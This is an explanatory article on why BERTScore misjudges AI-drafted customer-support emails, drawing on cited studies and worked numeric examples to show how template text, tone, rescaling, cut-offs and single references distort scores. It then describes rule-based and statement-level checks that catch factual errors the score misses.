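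A message can have many good replies, which dialogue researchers call the one-to-many problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a caller who tells an emergency operator about a break-in. The reference reply is "When was this break-in?", but "Was anything stolen?" and "I will send someone right away" are also good replies. Neither means the same as the reference, so even a perfect measure of similarity in meaning would score them low. *CausalScore* (2024) lists BERTScore among the metrics that can't handle this problem.

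Gupta and colleagues tested whether more references make automatic scores agree better with human ratings. They asked crowdworkers to write four extra replies for each of 6,740 points in everyday conversations. They also collected human ratings of five replies to each of 100 conversations and compared the ratings with scores from eleven automatic metrics. When a reply had several references, they kept the score for the closest one, as BERTScore does.

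Every metric correlated better with human judgments when it had five references instead of one. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.22 for ROUGE-L and from 0.13 to 0.24 for Greedy Matching, which pairs words by their vectors much as BERTScore does but ignores context. These correlations are still weak, and the best of the eleven metrics stayed below 0.3. BERTScore was not among them, and the conversations were casual, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size for emails.

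Good answers to an email can also vary a lot. Shay, Davidson and Grinberg (2024), in *EnronSR*, compared human and machine replies to the same messages from Enron, a US energy company whose emails became public. They recreated the accounts of 150 employees in Gmail, sent them a sample of the old messages, and recorded the suggestions from Smart Reply, a Google feature that offers three short answers. For 3,406 emails, they had both a human reply and at least one suggestion.

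The suggestions averaged 3.2 words, while the first sentences of the human replies averaged 10.1. Shay and colleagues measured sentence-embedding similarity between each human reply and the closest suggestion, and the average was 0.25. The average for full replies from GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, was 0.31.

The conclusion that models could align more closely with people is reasonable for three-word suggestions, but a low similarity to the one reply an employee sent doesn't show that the machine's reply was bad. GPT-3 received the incoming email and an instruction to write a response, but no information about the employee's calendar or what the employee wanted. If a colleague proposes lunch on Tuesday, "Sorry, I'm away" and "Yes, see you there" are both good replies, and only the employee knows which is true.

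### Greetings, apologies and template phrases

Shared phrases cause the opposite distortion by raising the score of a reply that answers nothing. Suppose every reply from a company contains this template: "Dear Ms Lee, thank you for your email. We are sorry for the trouble. Please write back with any other questions. Kind regards, Customer Support". The template has 30 tokens, counting punctuation, and the answer in the middle has ten, as in "We refunded the extra $240 to you today."

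If the template tokens have an average best match of $t$ and the content tokens have an average of $c$, the score for the whole email is

$$\frac{30t+10c}{40}$$

The table applies this formula to four replies of equal length, for which precision and recall are the same. The cosines are invented, except for 0.83, which is roughly the score for two unrelated English sentences with RoBERTa-large.

| Reply | Content (10 tokens) | Template (30 tokens) | Whole email |
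|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, company template | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.980 |
| Wrong amount, company template | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.978 |
| No answer, company template | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.950 |
| Right answer, employee's own greeting and closing | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.920 |

The wrong amount lowers the content score by 0.01 but the whole email's score by only 0.0025, because the content makes up a quarter of the tokens. The gap between the right answer and no answer also shrinks, from 0.12 to 0.03. The reply that answers nothing then scores higher than a correct reply with a personal greeting and closing.

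This can happen without a fixed template, as in Reply E, which consists almost entirely of courtesies. Against a reference that also thanks the customer and apologizes, most of its tokens would match well, so its precision would be high. Its recall would be lower, because the refund and the date would have no counterpart in the reply.

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BackTrend*, found a similar effect in much shorter texts. In their test, an AI system must name the early, little-noticed lines of research that led to an established topic, such as large language models. They compared the answers of seven systems with 66 lines of research that experts had confirmed.

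When an LLM judge compared the seven systems' answers with the experts' list, their F1 scores ranged from 4.4 to 10.1 out of 100, and two human annotators gave similarly low results. BERTScore put all seven systems between 80.8 and 83.3. It ranked only 9 of the 21 pairs of systems in the same order as the judge, and gave its second-highest score to the system the judge ranked last. The order is uncertain because the judge's scores are also close together, but BERTScore's scores are far higher than the judge's.

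Zhou and colleagues explain that all the answers are short phrases built from the same vocabulary, such as "learning", "model" and "language". Without rescaling, even unrelated phrases from the field score above 85. In two cases, BERTScore rated a wrong answer above the right one:

| Reference | Right answer and its score | Wrong answer and its score |
|---|---|---|
| long-context understanding in large language models | Long-context dependence and context window limitations (90.1) | Interpretability and mechanistic understanding deficits (91.2) |
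| retrieval-augmented language models | Retrieval-augmented generation (89.6) | Program-aided and code-interpreted reasoning (89.8) |

In the first row, the reference is about how well a model handles long texts. The wrong answer is about working out what happens inside a model, but it contains the word "understanding". Zhou and colleagues attribute both errors to shared phrase patterns of this kind.

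The effect is probably weaker for complete replies, because emails have more words to distinguish them than five-word phrases do. But a company's emails also draw on a small vocabulary. "Your refund request is under review" and "Your cancellation request is under review" differ only in the word that tells the customer which request is being reviewed.

### Tone

A reply can be on topic and still sound wrong. In *I Can't Reply with That*, a study of email reply suggestions (Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues, 2021), one interviewee said of emotionally mismatched suggestions that "it's not just a relevance problem, it's a problem of empathy".

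In *EmoStance*, Jin, Ge and Tian (2026) measured reference similarity and human preference separately for empathetic replies. They built a system that first predicts how a listener should respond to the speaker's feelings and then writes the reply. They compared it with seven others, all based on the same language model. In a blind test, 20 people compared pairs of replies, one from EmoStance and one from another system, and judged which was better on a particular quality, such as whether it used the details of the conversation.

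| System | BERTScore F1 | Generic replies | Judgments won by EmoStance, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoStance | 0.652 | 42% | – |
| Sibyl | 0.649 | 17% | 43% |
| EmPO-DPO | 0.648 | 14% | 58% |
| Model fine-tuned on the dialogues | 0.644 | 26% | 63% |
| Model told in the prompt to respond to feelings | 0.635 | 1% | 57% |
| Model with no extra instructions | 0.635 | 2% | 54% |
| CASE | 0.624 | 47% | 78% |
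| APTNESS | 0.619 | 0.2% | 74% |

Human judges preferred EmoStance to CASE and APTNESS, the two systems with the lowest BERTScores, and these were the only statistically clear results. Among the other systems, BERTScore is little help in predicting which replies people preferred. EmoStance had the highest BERTScore, but people chose Sibyl's reply 35 times and EmoStance's 26 times, a difference that could be due to chance.

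A simple rule also counted replies as generic if they matched fixed stock phrases or had at most four tokens. EmoStance had many generic replies despite its high BERTScore. But CASE had even more and a low BERTScore, so generic wording doesn't automatically raise the score. Jin and colleagues treat the reference as one plausible reply among several, and say that similarity to it doesn't show that a reply is empathetic or natural.

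Refusals are a harder test of tone in business email. For *A Genre, Scoring, and Authorship Analysis of AI-Generated and Human-Written Refusal Emails*, Wilson and Rose (2025) collected 54 emails in March 2024, with 18 from ChatGPT 3.5, 18 from Gemini and 18 from six experienced trainers in business communication. Half the emails turned down a colleague who wanted someone to take over a workshop, and half turned down a client who wanted more participants than the workshop allowed. Teachers of business writing rated each email from 0 to 5 on clarity, credibility and connection with the reader, without knowing who had written it.

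The human emails averaged 11.2 out of 15, Gemini's 10.3 and ChatGPT's 8.9. The gap between the human emails and Gemini's could be due to chance. One of the researchers supplied a third of the ratings and presumably knew which emails came from AI, which may have affected the averages. The scores would probably change with other writers and newer models, so how the emails differed is a more lasting finding than their scores.

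| Step in the email | AI emails | Human emails to colleagues | Human emails to clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says explicitly that the answer is no | 100% | 78% | 33% |
| Offers an alternative or advice | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Names a next step | 100% | 44% | 78% |
| Expresses empathy | On average more than once per email | 44% | 11% |

The AI emails included almost every step for every reader and nearly always gave the refusal before the reason. The human writers gave the reason first and left out steps depending on the reader. Most of their emails to clients explained the limit and offered something else without saying no outright. Each human column covers only nine emails.

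A checklist of steps would therefore have favored the emails that people liked less. Whether a reply needs to name a next step depends on the reader, since a colleague may already know what happens next.

Implied refusals also make poor references for BERTScore. Suppose the reference is "The room holds twelve people, and we can offer a second session on Thursday." The reply "The room holds twelve people, and we can add two more chairs on Thursday" would grant the request that the reference refuses. It would probably still score higher than a clear and polite refusal, because the reference contains no word such as "unable" for the refusal to match.

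In some languages, the sender's rank relative to the recipient changes much of the wording. Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues give two versions of an email asking someone to review a report in *Evaluating LlaMA-2's Adaptation to Social Context in Japanese Emails via Fine-Tuning*. In translation, a subordinate writes "I would appreciate it if you could review it", and a manager writes "Please review it". The facts and the request are the same, but either version would be wrong from the other sender. If the reference comes from a manager, a correctly deferential email from a subordinate will score lower because its wording differs.

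Liu and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 2 on Japanese business emails, adding labels one at a time for facts such as the recipient's rank. The rank label clearly improved greetings and self-introductions. The version with every label wasn't always the best, and the models still confused people's relationships in complicated situations.

They also tested whether GPT-4 would agree with two human reviewers when grading six parts of an email, including the greeting and the signature. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With a prompt based on a few worked examples, agreement was poor, with kappa between 0.15 and 0.52. With a prompt that went through the parts one by one, kappa was between 0.73 and 1. The grading mostly checked whether each part was present and appropriate, which is easier to judge than whether an email sounds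 cold.

Rank had a smaller effect in the Enron emails. The Smart Reply suggestions were slightly closer to what employees wrote to superiors (0.29) than to what they wrote to peers (0.22). The suggestions and the human replies differed more in mood. About 81% of the suggestions were positive, and the human replies were negative twice as often as the suggestions. When one employee answered "I do not want my name in the article", Smart Reply offered "Will do", "Thanks, I'll take a look" and "Looks good to me", which are polite but agree to something the employee refused.

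### Preparing the reference replies

Much of this distortion comes from the references, so a team can reduce it before computing any scores.

The simplest step is to remove the template text from both the candidate and the reference. In the table above, this would raise the score of the reply with a personal greeting from 0.92 to 0.95, level with the other correct reply, and lower the score of the empty reply to 0.83. The team can find template text by searching for sentences that recur across many replies. It should read the list before deleting anything, because a sentence like "Your subscription stays active" may recur often and still answer a customer's question. Much of a reply's tone also comes from its greeting and apology, so the team has to check tone on the full email.

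Idf weighting can do some of this automatically. Suppose the ten content tokens each have a weight of 3. If the 30 template tokens occur in 95% of 999 references, each has a weight of about 0.05, and the template accounts for only 5% of the total weight. But if the company has four templates, each used in a quarter of the references, each template token has a weight of about 1.4, and the template accounts for 58% of the total. Deleting the template text works in both cases.

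Collecting several acceptable replies helps with cases like D. BERTScore already handles some rewording, so the extra references should differ in what they offer, with one for each remedy the policy allows. The Japanese collection already includes alternatives, since five people wrote an email for each of 770 situations. Some emails don't need extra references. *Towards Exploiting Background Knowledge for Building Conversation Systems* (2018) describes asking workers for three suitable replies to each message in a set of conversations. About 22% of the messages ended up with only one, in some cases because the question was factual and had a single right answer. A question about an invoice date also has a single right answer, while a complaint about a late delivery may have several good ones.

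Extra references have a drawback. If one reference promises a refund and another promises account credit, a candidate that promises both could have high recall against either, although the customer should get only one.

People can also find missing references by reviewing low-scoring replies. Zhou and colleagues took 100 answers that matched nothing on the experts' list and asked two annotators to judge them without seeing the list. One annotator found 57% defensible and the other 49%. If a team reviews 50 low-scoring replies and finds that half are fine, the score is often penalizing good alternatives, and the good replies can become new references.

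Past replies can also be wrong or out of date. Someone who knows the current rules should check each reference against the account record and today's policy. If the company stopped offering account credit in March, a February reference that offers it will raise the scores of candidates that break the new rule. Checking takes time, but a few hundred correct references are more useful than thousands of unchecked ones.

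Finally, a team should leave out emails whose right answer depends on information that the reference writer had and the system doesn't. In *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, hotel managers' replies often mentioned facts that weren't in the guest's review, and models trained on these pairs invented facts about guests and hotels. In a test, a system without the necessary information can only guess or stay vague, and a plausible invented date will score better against the reference than an honest "I'll check and let you know".

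To fix this, the researchers extracted the facts from each manager's reply and added them to the review before training. A team could do the same with its test emails instead of leaving them out, for example by telling the system that a $240 refund went out today. But this tests only whether the system words the facts well, because someone has already found them and decided on the refund. If the live system has to look up the account itself, the test should give it the account record and let it work out the answer.

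Leaving emails out also changes what the average score covers. Emails that need no account data are probably easier, such as questions about opening hours or how to reset a password. If a team drops 400 of 1,000 emails, it should report that beside the score, because the result applies only to the kind of email that remains.

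## Reading a similarity score reported as accuracy

A sales document for a drafting tool may claim that the tool "reaches 94% BERTScore", or even "94% accuracy (BERTScore)". This figure is an average of cosine similarities, taken first over the tokens of each reply and then over all the replies. Many readers will take it to mean that 94 of every 100 replies are right, but nobody has judged whether any single reply is right.

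Accuracy is usually the number of correct replies divided by the number checked, so at 94% accuracy, six customers in 100 get a wrong answer. With an average BERTScore of 0.94, anywhere from none to all of the 100 replies could be wrong. The score also doesn't mean that 94% of the words in each reply are right, because a wrong amount can match the right one almost perfectly and a harmless extra word can match nothing well.

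### Where 0.94 lies on the scale

Zhang and colleagues evaluated a set of German-to-English translations that had a raw BERTScore of 0.9433, a rescaled BERTScore of 0.6642 and a BLEU score of about 0.35. Someone could multiply these scores by 100 and report the same translations as 94%, 66% or 35% accurate, but none of these percentages is the share of translations that are correct.

Solving the rescaling formula for the baseline $b$ shows how the two BERTScore figures lead to the 0.83 for unrelated English sentences:

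$$b=\frac{F_1-\hat{F}_1}{1-\hat{F}_1}=\frac{0.9433-0.6642}{1-0.6642}=\frac{0.2791}{0.3358}\approx 0.83$$

A raw score of 0.94 is only 0.11 above that level, or about two-thirds of the way from unrelated text to identical text.

The same raw score means something else with multilingual BERT, whose baseline for German was about 0.61.

| Raw score | Rescaled, baseline 0.83 | Rescaled, baseline 0.61 |
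|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Neither a raw BERTScore of 0.94 nor a rescaled score of 0.66 is the share of replies that are correct. Rescaled scores can even be negative, which is impossible for a share.

### False conclusions with the same score

Entirely false texts can score as high as true ones. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) tested whether language models can write the conclusion of a medical meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier studies. They collected 81 published meta-analyses and used each one's conclusion as the reference.

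Seven models wrote conclusions under several conditions. In one, a model received only the title of the meta-analysis and reasoned step by step from what it had learned in training. In another, it received the abstracts of the studies that the meta-analysis had pooled, typically 11. In a third, it received the same abstracts after the researchers had negated their factual claims, so that an effective treatment would appear ineffective. None of the models rejected the negated abstracts, and they wrote coherent but false conclusions.

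Ha and colleagues scored all the conclusions with BERTScore and with a panel of three LLM judges, which used a detailed rubric to compare each conclusion with the reference. The table gives the range of scores across the seven models.

| What the model received | BERTScore F1 | LLM judges, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Title only | 0.830–0.850 | 1.77–2.90 |
| Title and true abstracts | 0.835–0.855 | 2.55–3.16 |
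| Title and negated abstracts | 0.840–0.845 | 0.98–1.19 |

Five of the seven models had a slightly higher BERTScore with the negated abstracts than with the true ones, one scored the same, and one scored lower. All the differences are within the standard error of about 0.01. The judges, by contrast, rated every model highest with the true abstracts and lowest with the negated ones, out of the three conditions.

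Nine people with medical or biological training checked the judges' marks on 20 meta-analyses. Their marks correlated with the judges' at between 0.65 and 0.81, but could still differ by 1.5 points or more on a single conclusion. The check covered only two of the models, and only conclusions from titles or true abstracts, so there is no direct evidence that people would grade the false conclusions as harshly. But the drop was at least 1.3 points for every model, and it is hard to see why people would rate false medical conclusions much higher than the judges did.

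Like a model with negated abstracts, a drafting tool that reads an outdated refund policy would write replies that use the right vocabulary in the right order but state the wrong rule. A high BERTScore therefore doesn't show a buyer that the tool is working from the right records.

### A fixed answer that ignores the input

A system can sometimes get a respectable score without using its input. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the group that developed BERTScore), in *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, study systems that try to reconstruct the words a person hears from recordings of brain activity. They scored a few short phrases, treating each as if a system had produced it for every recording. They also calculated the word error rate, which is the number of words to insert, delete or replace to get the reference, divided by the length of the reference. A rate near 1 means almost nothing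 was right.

| Fixed output | BERTScore F1 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "the the" | 0.868 | 0.953 |
| "the" | 0.826 | 0.965 |
| "In the eye the" | 0.814 | 0.964 |
| "I don't know" | 0.800 | 0.997 |

An earlier system that decoded real brain recordings had a reported BERTScore of about 0.84, which is lower than the score for "the the". The two scores come from different papers and may use different settings. Still, a reader who saw only the 0.84 couldn't know that a meaningless output scores about as high.

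The word "the" probably scores so high because almost every English sentence contains a close match for it, which raises precision. Recall stays fairly high too, because every word in the reference must be matched to something, and even poor matches have high cosines with this kind of model.

Actual accuracy figures also need this kind of comparison. In another test from the same paper, a system had to pick the next word that a person heard. It was right 90.6% of the time with real brain recordings and 66.3% of the time with random noise. The noise was as long as the recordings it replaced, and the length revealed a lot about which sentence the person had heard. When the researchers cut all the recordings to the same length, accuracy fell to 5.1% with real recordings and 1.5% with noise.

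For support email, a useful baseline is a standard acknowledgement that could answer any message, such as "Thank you for your email. We have received your request and will reply within two working days." A team can score this text against every reference in the test. If it gets 0.89 and the tool gets 0.94, the tool adds 0.05 over the baseline.

### Eight wrong amounts in a high average

The next example uses invented scores. Two systems each answer 100 billing emails. System A copies the company's usual wording and gets 92 replies right, with a BERTScore of 0.97 each. The other eight have a wrong amount and score 0.96. System B gets all 100 replies right but in its own words, and each scores 0.93. The averages are

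$$\text{A}=\frac{92\times0.97+8\times0.96}{100}=0.969 \qquad \text{B}=0.930$$

System A scores 0.039 higher although it makes all the mistakes. With a baseline of 0.83, the rescaled averages are 0.82 and 0.59, so rescaling widens the worse system's lead to 0.23. At a support desk that receives 1,200 emails a day, an error rate of 8% would mean 96 wrong amounts daily.

Correcting all eight errors would raise A's average by 0.0008. Among the three German-to-English systems that Zhang and colleagues compared, the gap in raw recall between the highest and the lowest was also 0.0008 (0.9425 and 0.9417), so a difference that small could have many causes. If all 100 of A's replies had the wrong amount, its average would be 0.96, still above B's, so in this example A could outscore B with any number of errors.

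Reporting the spread of the scores as well as the average is more useful, but mainly for finding another kind of failure. Suppose one tool scores close to 0.94 on every email, while another scores 0.96 on 90 emails and 0.76 on ten. Both average 0.94, but the second tool probably sent ten replies that were off the subject or left out most of the answer. Wrong amounts don't stand out in this way, because two correct replies can easily differ by more than the 0.01 that separates A's right and wrong replies.

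### Borrowed cut-offs

Some reports give the percentage of replies that score above a cut-off. For instance, "94% of replies passed" may mean only that 94% scored above 0.8. This is at least a percentage of replies, but it depends on the cut-off. The table applies three cut-offs to systems A and B.

| Cut-off | A's replies that pass | Wrong amounts among them | B's replies that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
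| 0.92 | 100 | 8 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.965 | 92 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.95, system A has a pass rate of 100% and system B, which made no mistakes, has a pass rate of 0%. Any cut-off low enough to pass all of B's replies also passes A's wrong ones, because the wrong ones score higher.

Even a carefully chosen cut-off may not suit another task. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, needed to label answers as right or wrong to test methods for predicting when a language model is mistaken. They used a BERTScore cut-off of 0.8 because it agreed best with human raters. Four people rated each of 450 answers to factual questions, judging whether it meant the same as the reference.

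A cut-off of 0.8 is a poor choice for emails. The model was told to answer in one brief sentence, and each question had a single right answer, which isn't true of most complaints. Santilli and colleagues also found that the best cut-off for such metrics varied between sets of questions and depended heavily on how wordy the answers were. Long emails scored against long references would probably need a very different value.

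With RoBERTa-large, a cut-off of 0.8 is below the baseline, so it would accept many replies to the wrong email. The same cut-off can work for short answers because a one-sentence answer shares few tokens with a two-word reference, so even correct answers score lower.

A poor cut-off can make a metric useless. In some of Santilli and colleagues' tests, nearly every answer got the same label, and agreement with the raters fell to zero. LLM judges and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another, agreed with the raters more than BERTScore did with a cut-off of 0.8. A team can avoid the mismatch between tasks by grading a sample of its own replies and choosing a cut-off based on those grades, but this doesn't solve the problem in the table above.

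The choice of metric can also distort claims about how well a tool flags its own mistakes. Santilli and colleagues compared eight methods for estimating how likely an answer is to be wrong with simple baselines that used only the answer's length. Length alone did about as well as the eight methods when BERTScore or a similar metric was used to label answers as wrong, but it came last when LLM judges labeled them. BERTScore tends to give long answers lower scores, so a method that rates long answers as more likely to be wrong appears to predict errors. If a vendor says that its tool "catches 90% of bad drafts", a buyer should ask who or what judged the drafts.

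### A reported score with other evidence beside it

The hotel-review test in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* is a good case for practice because the paper reports both a BERTScore and human comparisons of the replies. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 on hotel managers' replies from TripAdvisor and compared it with GPT-4 and six other systems on 2,000 negative and 1,000 positive reviews. Three people with experience of hotels then compared replies to 200 of the negative reviews and 50 of the positive ones, without knowing which system had written each reply.

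| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaled BERTScore F1, trained model | 0.2087 | 0.3864 |
| Rescaled BERTScore F1, GPT-4 | 0.1784 | 0.2850 |
| Relative gain in BERTScore | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| People preferred the trained model | 71.8% | 32.0% |
| People preferred GPT-4 | 7.2% | 22.7% |
| Ties | 21.0% | 45.3% |

The scores are low because the researchers rescaled them, so 0.21 doesn't mean that one reply in five was right. The 17% gain also depends on the rescaling. With a baseline of 0.83, the raw scores for the negative reviews would be about 0.865 and 0.860, a gain of 0.6%. Both percentages would describe the same gap, so a "percentage improvement in BERTScore" is hard to interpret without the scores used to calculate it.

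The trained model did better in both human judgments and BERTScore. The gain in BERTScore was twice as large for positive reviews as for negative ones, but people saw a big improvement only for negative ones. The researchers suggest that replying to praise is easier, so any competent system does it well. Someone with only the BERTScore figures would have wrongly concluded that the training helped most with positive reviews.

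The researchers decided against using GPT-4 as a judge, partly because it was one of the systems in the test and LLM judges tend to favor their own writing. That was sensible, but BERTScore is biased toward the trained model, as in the banking test, because only that model had learned from replies like the references. The result is convincing because of the human comparisons, at least for negative reviews.

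The people in the test also preferred the trained model's replies to the managers' own. For positive reviews, they chose the model's reply 50.0% of the time and the manager's 38.7%. For negative reviews, they also clearly favored the model's. The managers' replies were the references, so a system with a perfect BERTScore would have written replies that these people liked less.

The researchers also counted invented facts. Three people read replies to 40 negative reviews and listed every fact that the guest's review neither stated nor implied.

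| System | Invented facts per reply | Rescaled BERTScore F1, all negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.07 | 0.2087 |
| Untrained Llama 2 that looked up facts about the hotel | 0.28 | 0.1591 |
| Full method without the added facts in training | 5.83 | 0.1236 |

BERTScore ranked the three systems correctly, but the gaps between their scores are misleading. The first two systems invented almost nothing, while the third invented nearly six facts per reply. Yet the BERTScore gap is larger between the first and second systems (0.050) than between the second and third (0.036). A hotel that wants to avoid false statements about its guests would learn much more from the count of invented facts.

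### Questions to put to a reported figure

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Which model and layer produced the score? | A raw 0.94 can be 0.65 or 0.85 after rescaling, depending on the model. |
| Is the figure raw or rescaled? | The same replies can score 0.94 or 0.66, and a small raw gain can become a large percentage. |
| Who wrote the references? | References that began as the tool's own drafts raise its score. |
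| What does a standard acknowledgement score on the same emails? | Only the part of the score above this level reflects what the tool does with the email. |
| How widely do the scores vary? | A few very low scores may be replies that miss the subject. |
| How many replies contain a critical error? | The average can't supply this number. |
| Did people grade any replies, and how many? | Human grades show whether a higher score came with better replies. |

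A buyer can answer the first two questions from the settings code that the software prints. A seller who can't provide that code may not know how the figure was calculated.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the seller of the tool with "94% BERTScore" gives these answers. The figure is a raw RoBERTa-large score, and employees wrote the references without seeing any drafts. A standard acknowledgement scores 0.89, and one reply in ten scores below 0.88. Two support employees read 200 of the replies and found a critical error in 12.

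The most useful of these numbers is the error rate of 6% (12 in 200). Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 3.5% and 10%. The similarity score of 0.94 shows only that the replies are somewhat closer to the employees' wording than an acknowledgement that answers nothing. The buyer can use the low scores to choose which replies to read first.

In some cases, a single BERTScore figure isn't a usable measure of reply quality, even if the seller answers every question. The clearest case is email about money, dates or contract terms. Another is comparing a tool trained on the company's past replies with a general-purpose one. A third is email that has several good answers but only one reference.

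Accuracy figures from two sellers are comparable only if both tools answered the same emails and the same software scored their replies against the same references. If one seller tested mostly password questions and the other mostly billing disputes, the first tool may score higher because its emails were easier.

A buyer should ask whether the developers used BERTScore to train or select the tool, because that can raise the score without improving the answers.

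## Testing reply quality with BERTScore and other checks

A team that tests its own drafts can use the customer's email, the account record and the policy, which BERTScore doesn't use. It makes sense to run simple, exact checks first, so that people and LLM judges only review what a program can't settle. BERTScore comes last, because its results mean little until the team knows which replies are faulty.

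### What counts as an unacceptable reply

The first task is to list the errors that make a reply unfit to send. For the double charge, these could be a wrong amount or date, a denial of something the company has done, a promise that policy doesn't allow, or an unanswered question. A second list could cover faults that lower a reply's grade without failing it, such as a missing apology.

Without such a list, graders apply their own standards. In *Self-Improving Customer Review Response Generation Based on LLMs*, Azov, Pelc and colleagues (2024) rated generated replies to 49 reviews of an Intel app on a scale of 1 to 5. Their agreement on accuracy, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, was 0.26 for one group of reviews and 0.44 for the other. Their agreement on relevance was no higher than 0.20, but nearly every reply got a 5 for relevance, and alpha falls when the scores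 hardly vary.

Yes-or-no questions with written exceptions leave less room for graders' personal standards. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), Wu, Zhao and colleagues at Airbnb asked whether a summary of a support case covered the commitments the agent had made to the customer. Their instructions define a commitment as something the agent will do after the conversation, so a promise already kept doesn't count. They also exclude offers to send a recap. An email team might add an exception that accepts "by the end of the week" if the record says Friday.

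A team that grades replies on a scale should decide in advance which scores count as a pass. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) had people compare a model's recommended car repairs with the repairs in warranty records. People scored each recommendation from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and a score of 0.8 or higher, meaning at most minor omissions, counted as correct. The best model's accuracy of 81.5% is therefore the share of its outputs that people scored 0.8 or higher.

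Accuracy also depends on which outputs are counted. Mo and colleagues calculated it only for outputs with usable content. One untrained model scored 56%, but only 8% of its 200 outputs were usable, so it was correct on about nine of the 200. An email test should count a missing or unfinished draft as a failure.

### Sampling and labeling the emails

Emails from a continuous stretch of days represent the work better than hand-picked examples. When Braun analyzed 1,300 consecutive emails to the energy broker, the five main topics covered only 56% of them, and no other topic came up more than about ten times. A test built only from those five topics would have left out almost half the mail.

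A team may want extra test examples of rare emails where a bad reply would do serious harm. It then has to weight the error rate for each type of email by that type's share of the actual mail. Suppose billing disputes make up 5% of the mail but 100 of the 300 test emails, and 30% of the replies to disputes are faulty, compared with 6% of the other replies. The raw error rate in the test is 14%, but the rate for the actual mail is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 6% = 7.2%.

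The sample size also limits the precision of the result. If 60 of 300 replies are faulty, the true rate is probably between 16% and 25%. Even if none of 100 replies are faulty, the true rate could still be about 3%.

Two people should label each reply separately, with the account record and the policy in front of them but without knowing which system wrote it. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers checked a model's answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant legal texts. Without special legal training, they reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, which is close to perfect agreement. If the two labelers disagree about an email, the definition of an unacceptable reply probably needs another line.

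It also helps to plant single-word errors, such as a wrong amount or an added "not", in some of the correct replies, because the team then knows what each check should find.

### Checking amounts, dates and names by rule

A program can find the amounts, dates, names and reference numbers in a reply and compare them with the account record. It must first put them in a common format, so that "$240", "$240.00" and "240 dollars" become the same value and "Friday" becomes a calendar date. Then it checks that every amount and date in the reply is in the record, and that the reply includes the ones the customer needs.

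Some types of these details are easy to extract, while others are harder. Kaur and colleagues tested the extraction step of JPMorgan's email system, which combines fixed rules with language models, on human-annotated emails. In the table, precision is the share of extracted details that were correct, and recall is the share of details in the emails that the system extracted.

| Detail | Precision | Recall |
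|---|---|---|
| Standard codes for securities | 100% | 100% |
| Identifiers for firms | 96.7% | 100% |
| Identifiers for clients | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| Trade volumes, amounts, currencies and dates | 67.3% | 90.5% |

Security codes follow published formats, so a rule can recognize them perfectly. Amounts and dates come in many forms, and about a third of the matches in the last row were wrong. Kaur and colleagues accepted this because a database lookup later removes many of the false matches. A team checking replies can also accept some false alarms, because a person can dismiss one much faster than a customer can correct a wrong amount.

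Numbers written as words need their own converter. Wu and colleagues found that French case summaries were less truthful than others, mainly because of numbers like "quatre-vingt-quatre", which means 84 but translates literally as "four-twenty-four".

In the double-charge example, reply B fails because $420 isn't in the record, and E fails because it contains neither the amount nor the date. A passes. D passes only if the team has listed account credit as an alternative to a payment by Friday. C also passes, because its amount and day are right and the rules don't check for "not". The rules would also miss a correct number used for the wrong thing, such as a refund of $480 when $480 is the total the customer paid.

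### Checking a reply statement by statement

Catching errors like the one in C requires checking what the reply tells the customer. *Beyond polite words* (2025), from the home-equity company Point, describes a way to do this for the company's emails. Someone first lists the statements expected in the reply to each test email, leaving out courtesies such as "I'm here to help". GPT-4.1 then extracts the statements from the draft reply and labels each one right, wrong (contradicts an expected statement) or extra (not on the list). It also marks which expected statements the draft covers.

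Point considered two other units for grading. Grading the whole answer at once is quick but doesn't separate a missing point from a false one. Splitting the text into the smallest facts would penalize a draft containing "mortgage received on July 15" when the list has only "mortgage received", even though the extra date is correct and harmless.

In Point's example, a customer asks how an application is going. The company already has both documents it needs, but the draft reply says it is still waiting for them.

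| Statement in the draft | Label |
|---|---|
| Identity document not received | Wrong |
| Mortgage statement not received | Wrong |
| Product education completed | Right |
| Check the dashboard regularly and complete the tasks | Right |
| Next step: submit the identity document | Extra |
| Next step: submit the mortgage statement | Extra |

| Expected statement | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Identity document received | No |
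| Mortgage document received | No |
| Education completed through the quiz | Yes |
| Estimate issued but not accepted | No |
| Next steps: check the dashboard and complete the tasks | Yes |

Three scores follow from these labels:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{right}}{\text{right}+\text{wrong}+\text{extra}}=\frac{2}{6}=0.33$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{covered}}{\text{expected}}=\frac{2}{5}=0.40 \qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{right}}{\text{right}+\text{wrong}}=\frac{2}{4}=0.50$$

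Precision and recall have the same names as in BERTScore, but here they count statements instead of averaging similarities. Accuracy leaves out the extra statements because they can't be checked against the list. This makes accuracy too high here, because the two extra statements repeat the mistake by telling the customer to send documents the company already has. Counting them as wrong would lower accuracy to 0.33.

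The draft also gives July 3 as the date the company requested the documents and July 4 as the date the customer passed the quiz. The extracted statements omit both dates, so both could be wrong without changing any of the three scores. The statement check therefore doesn't replace the exact comparison of dates and amounts.

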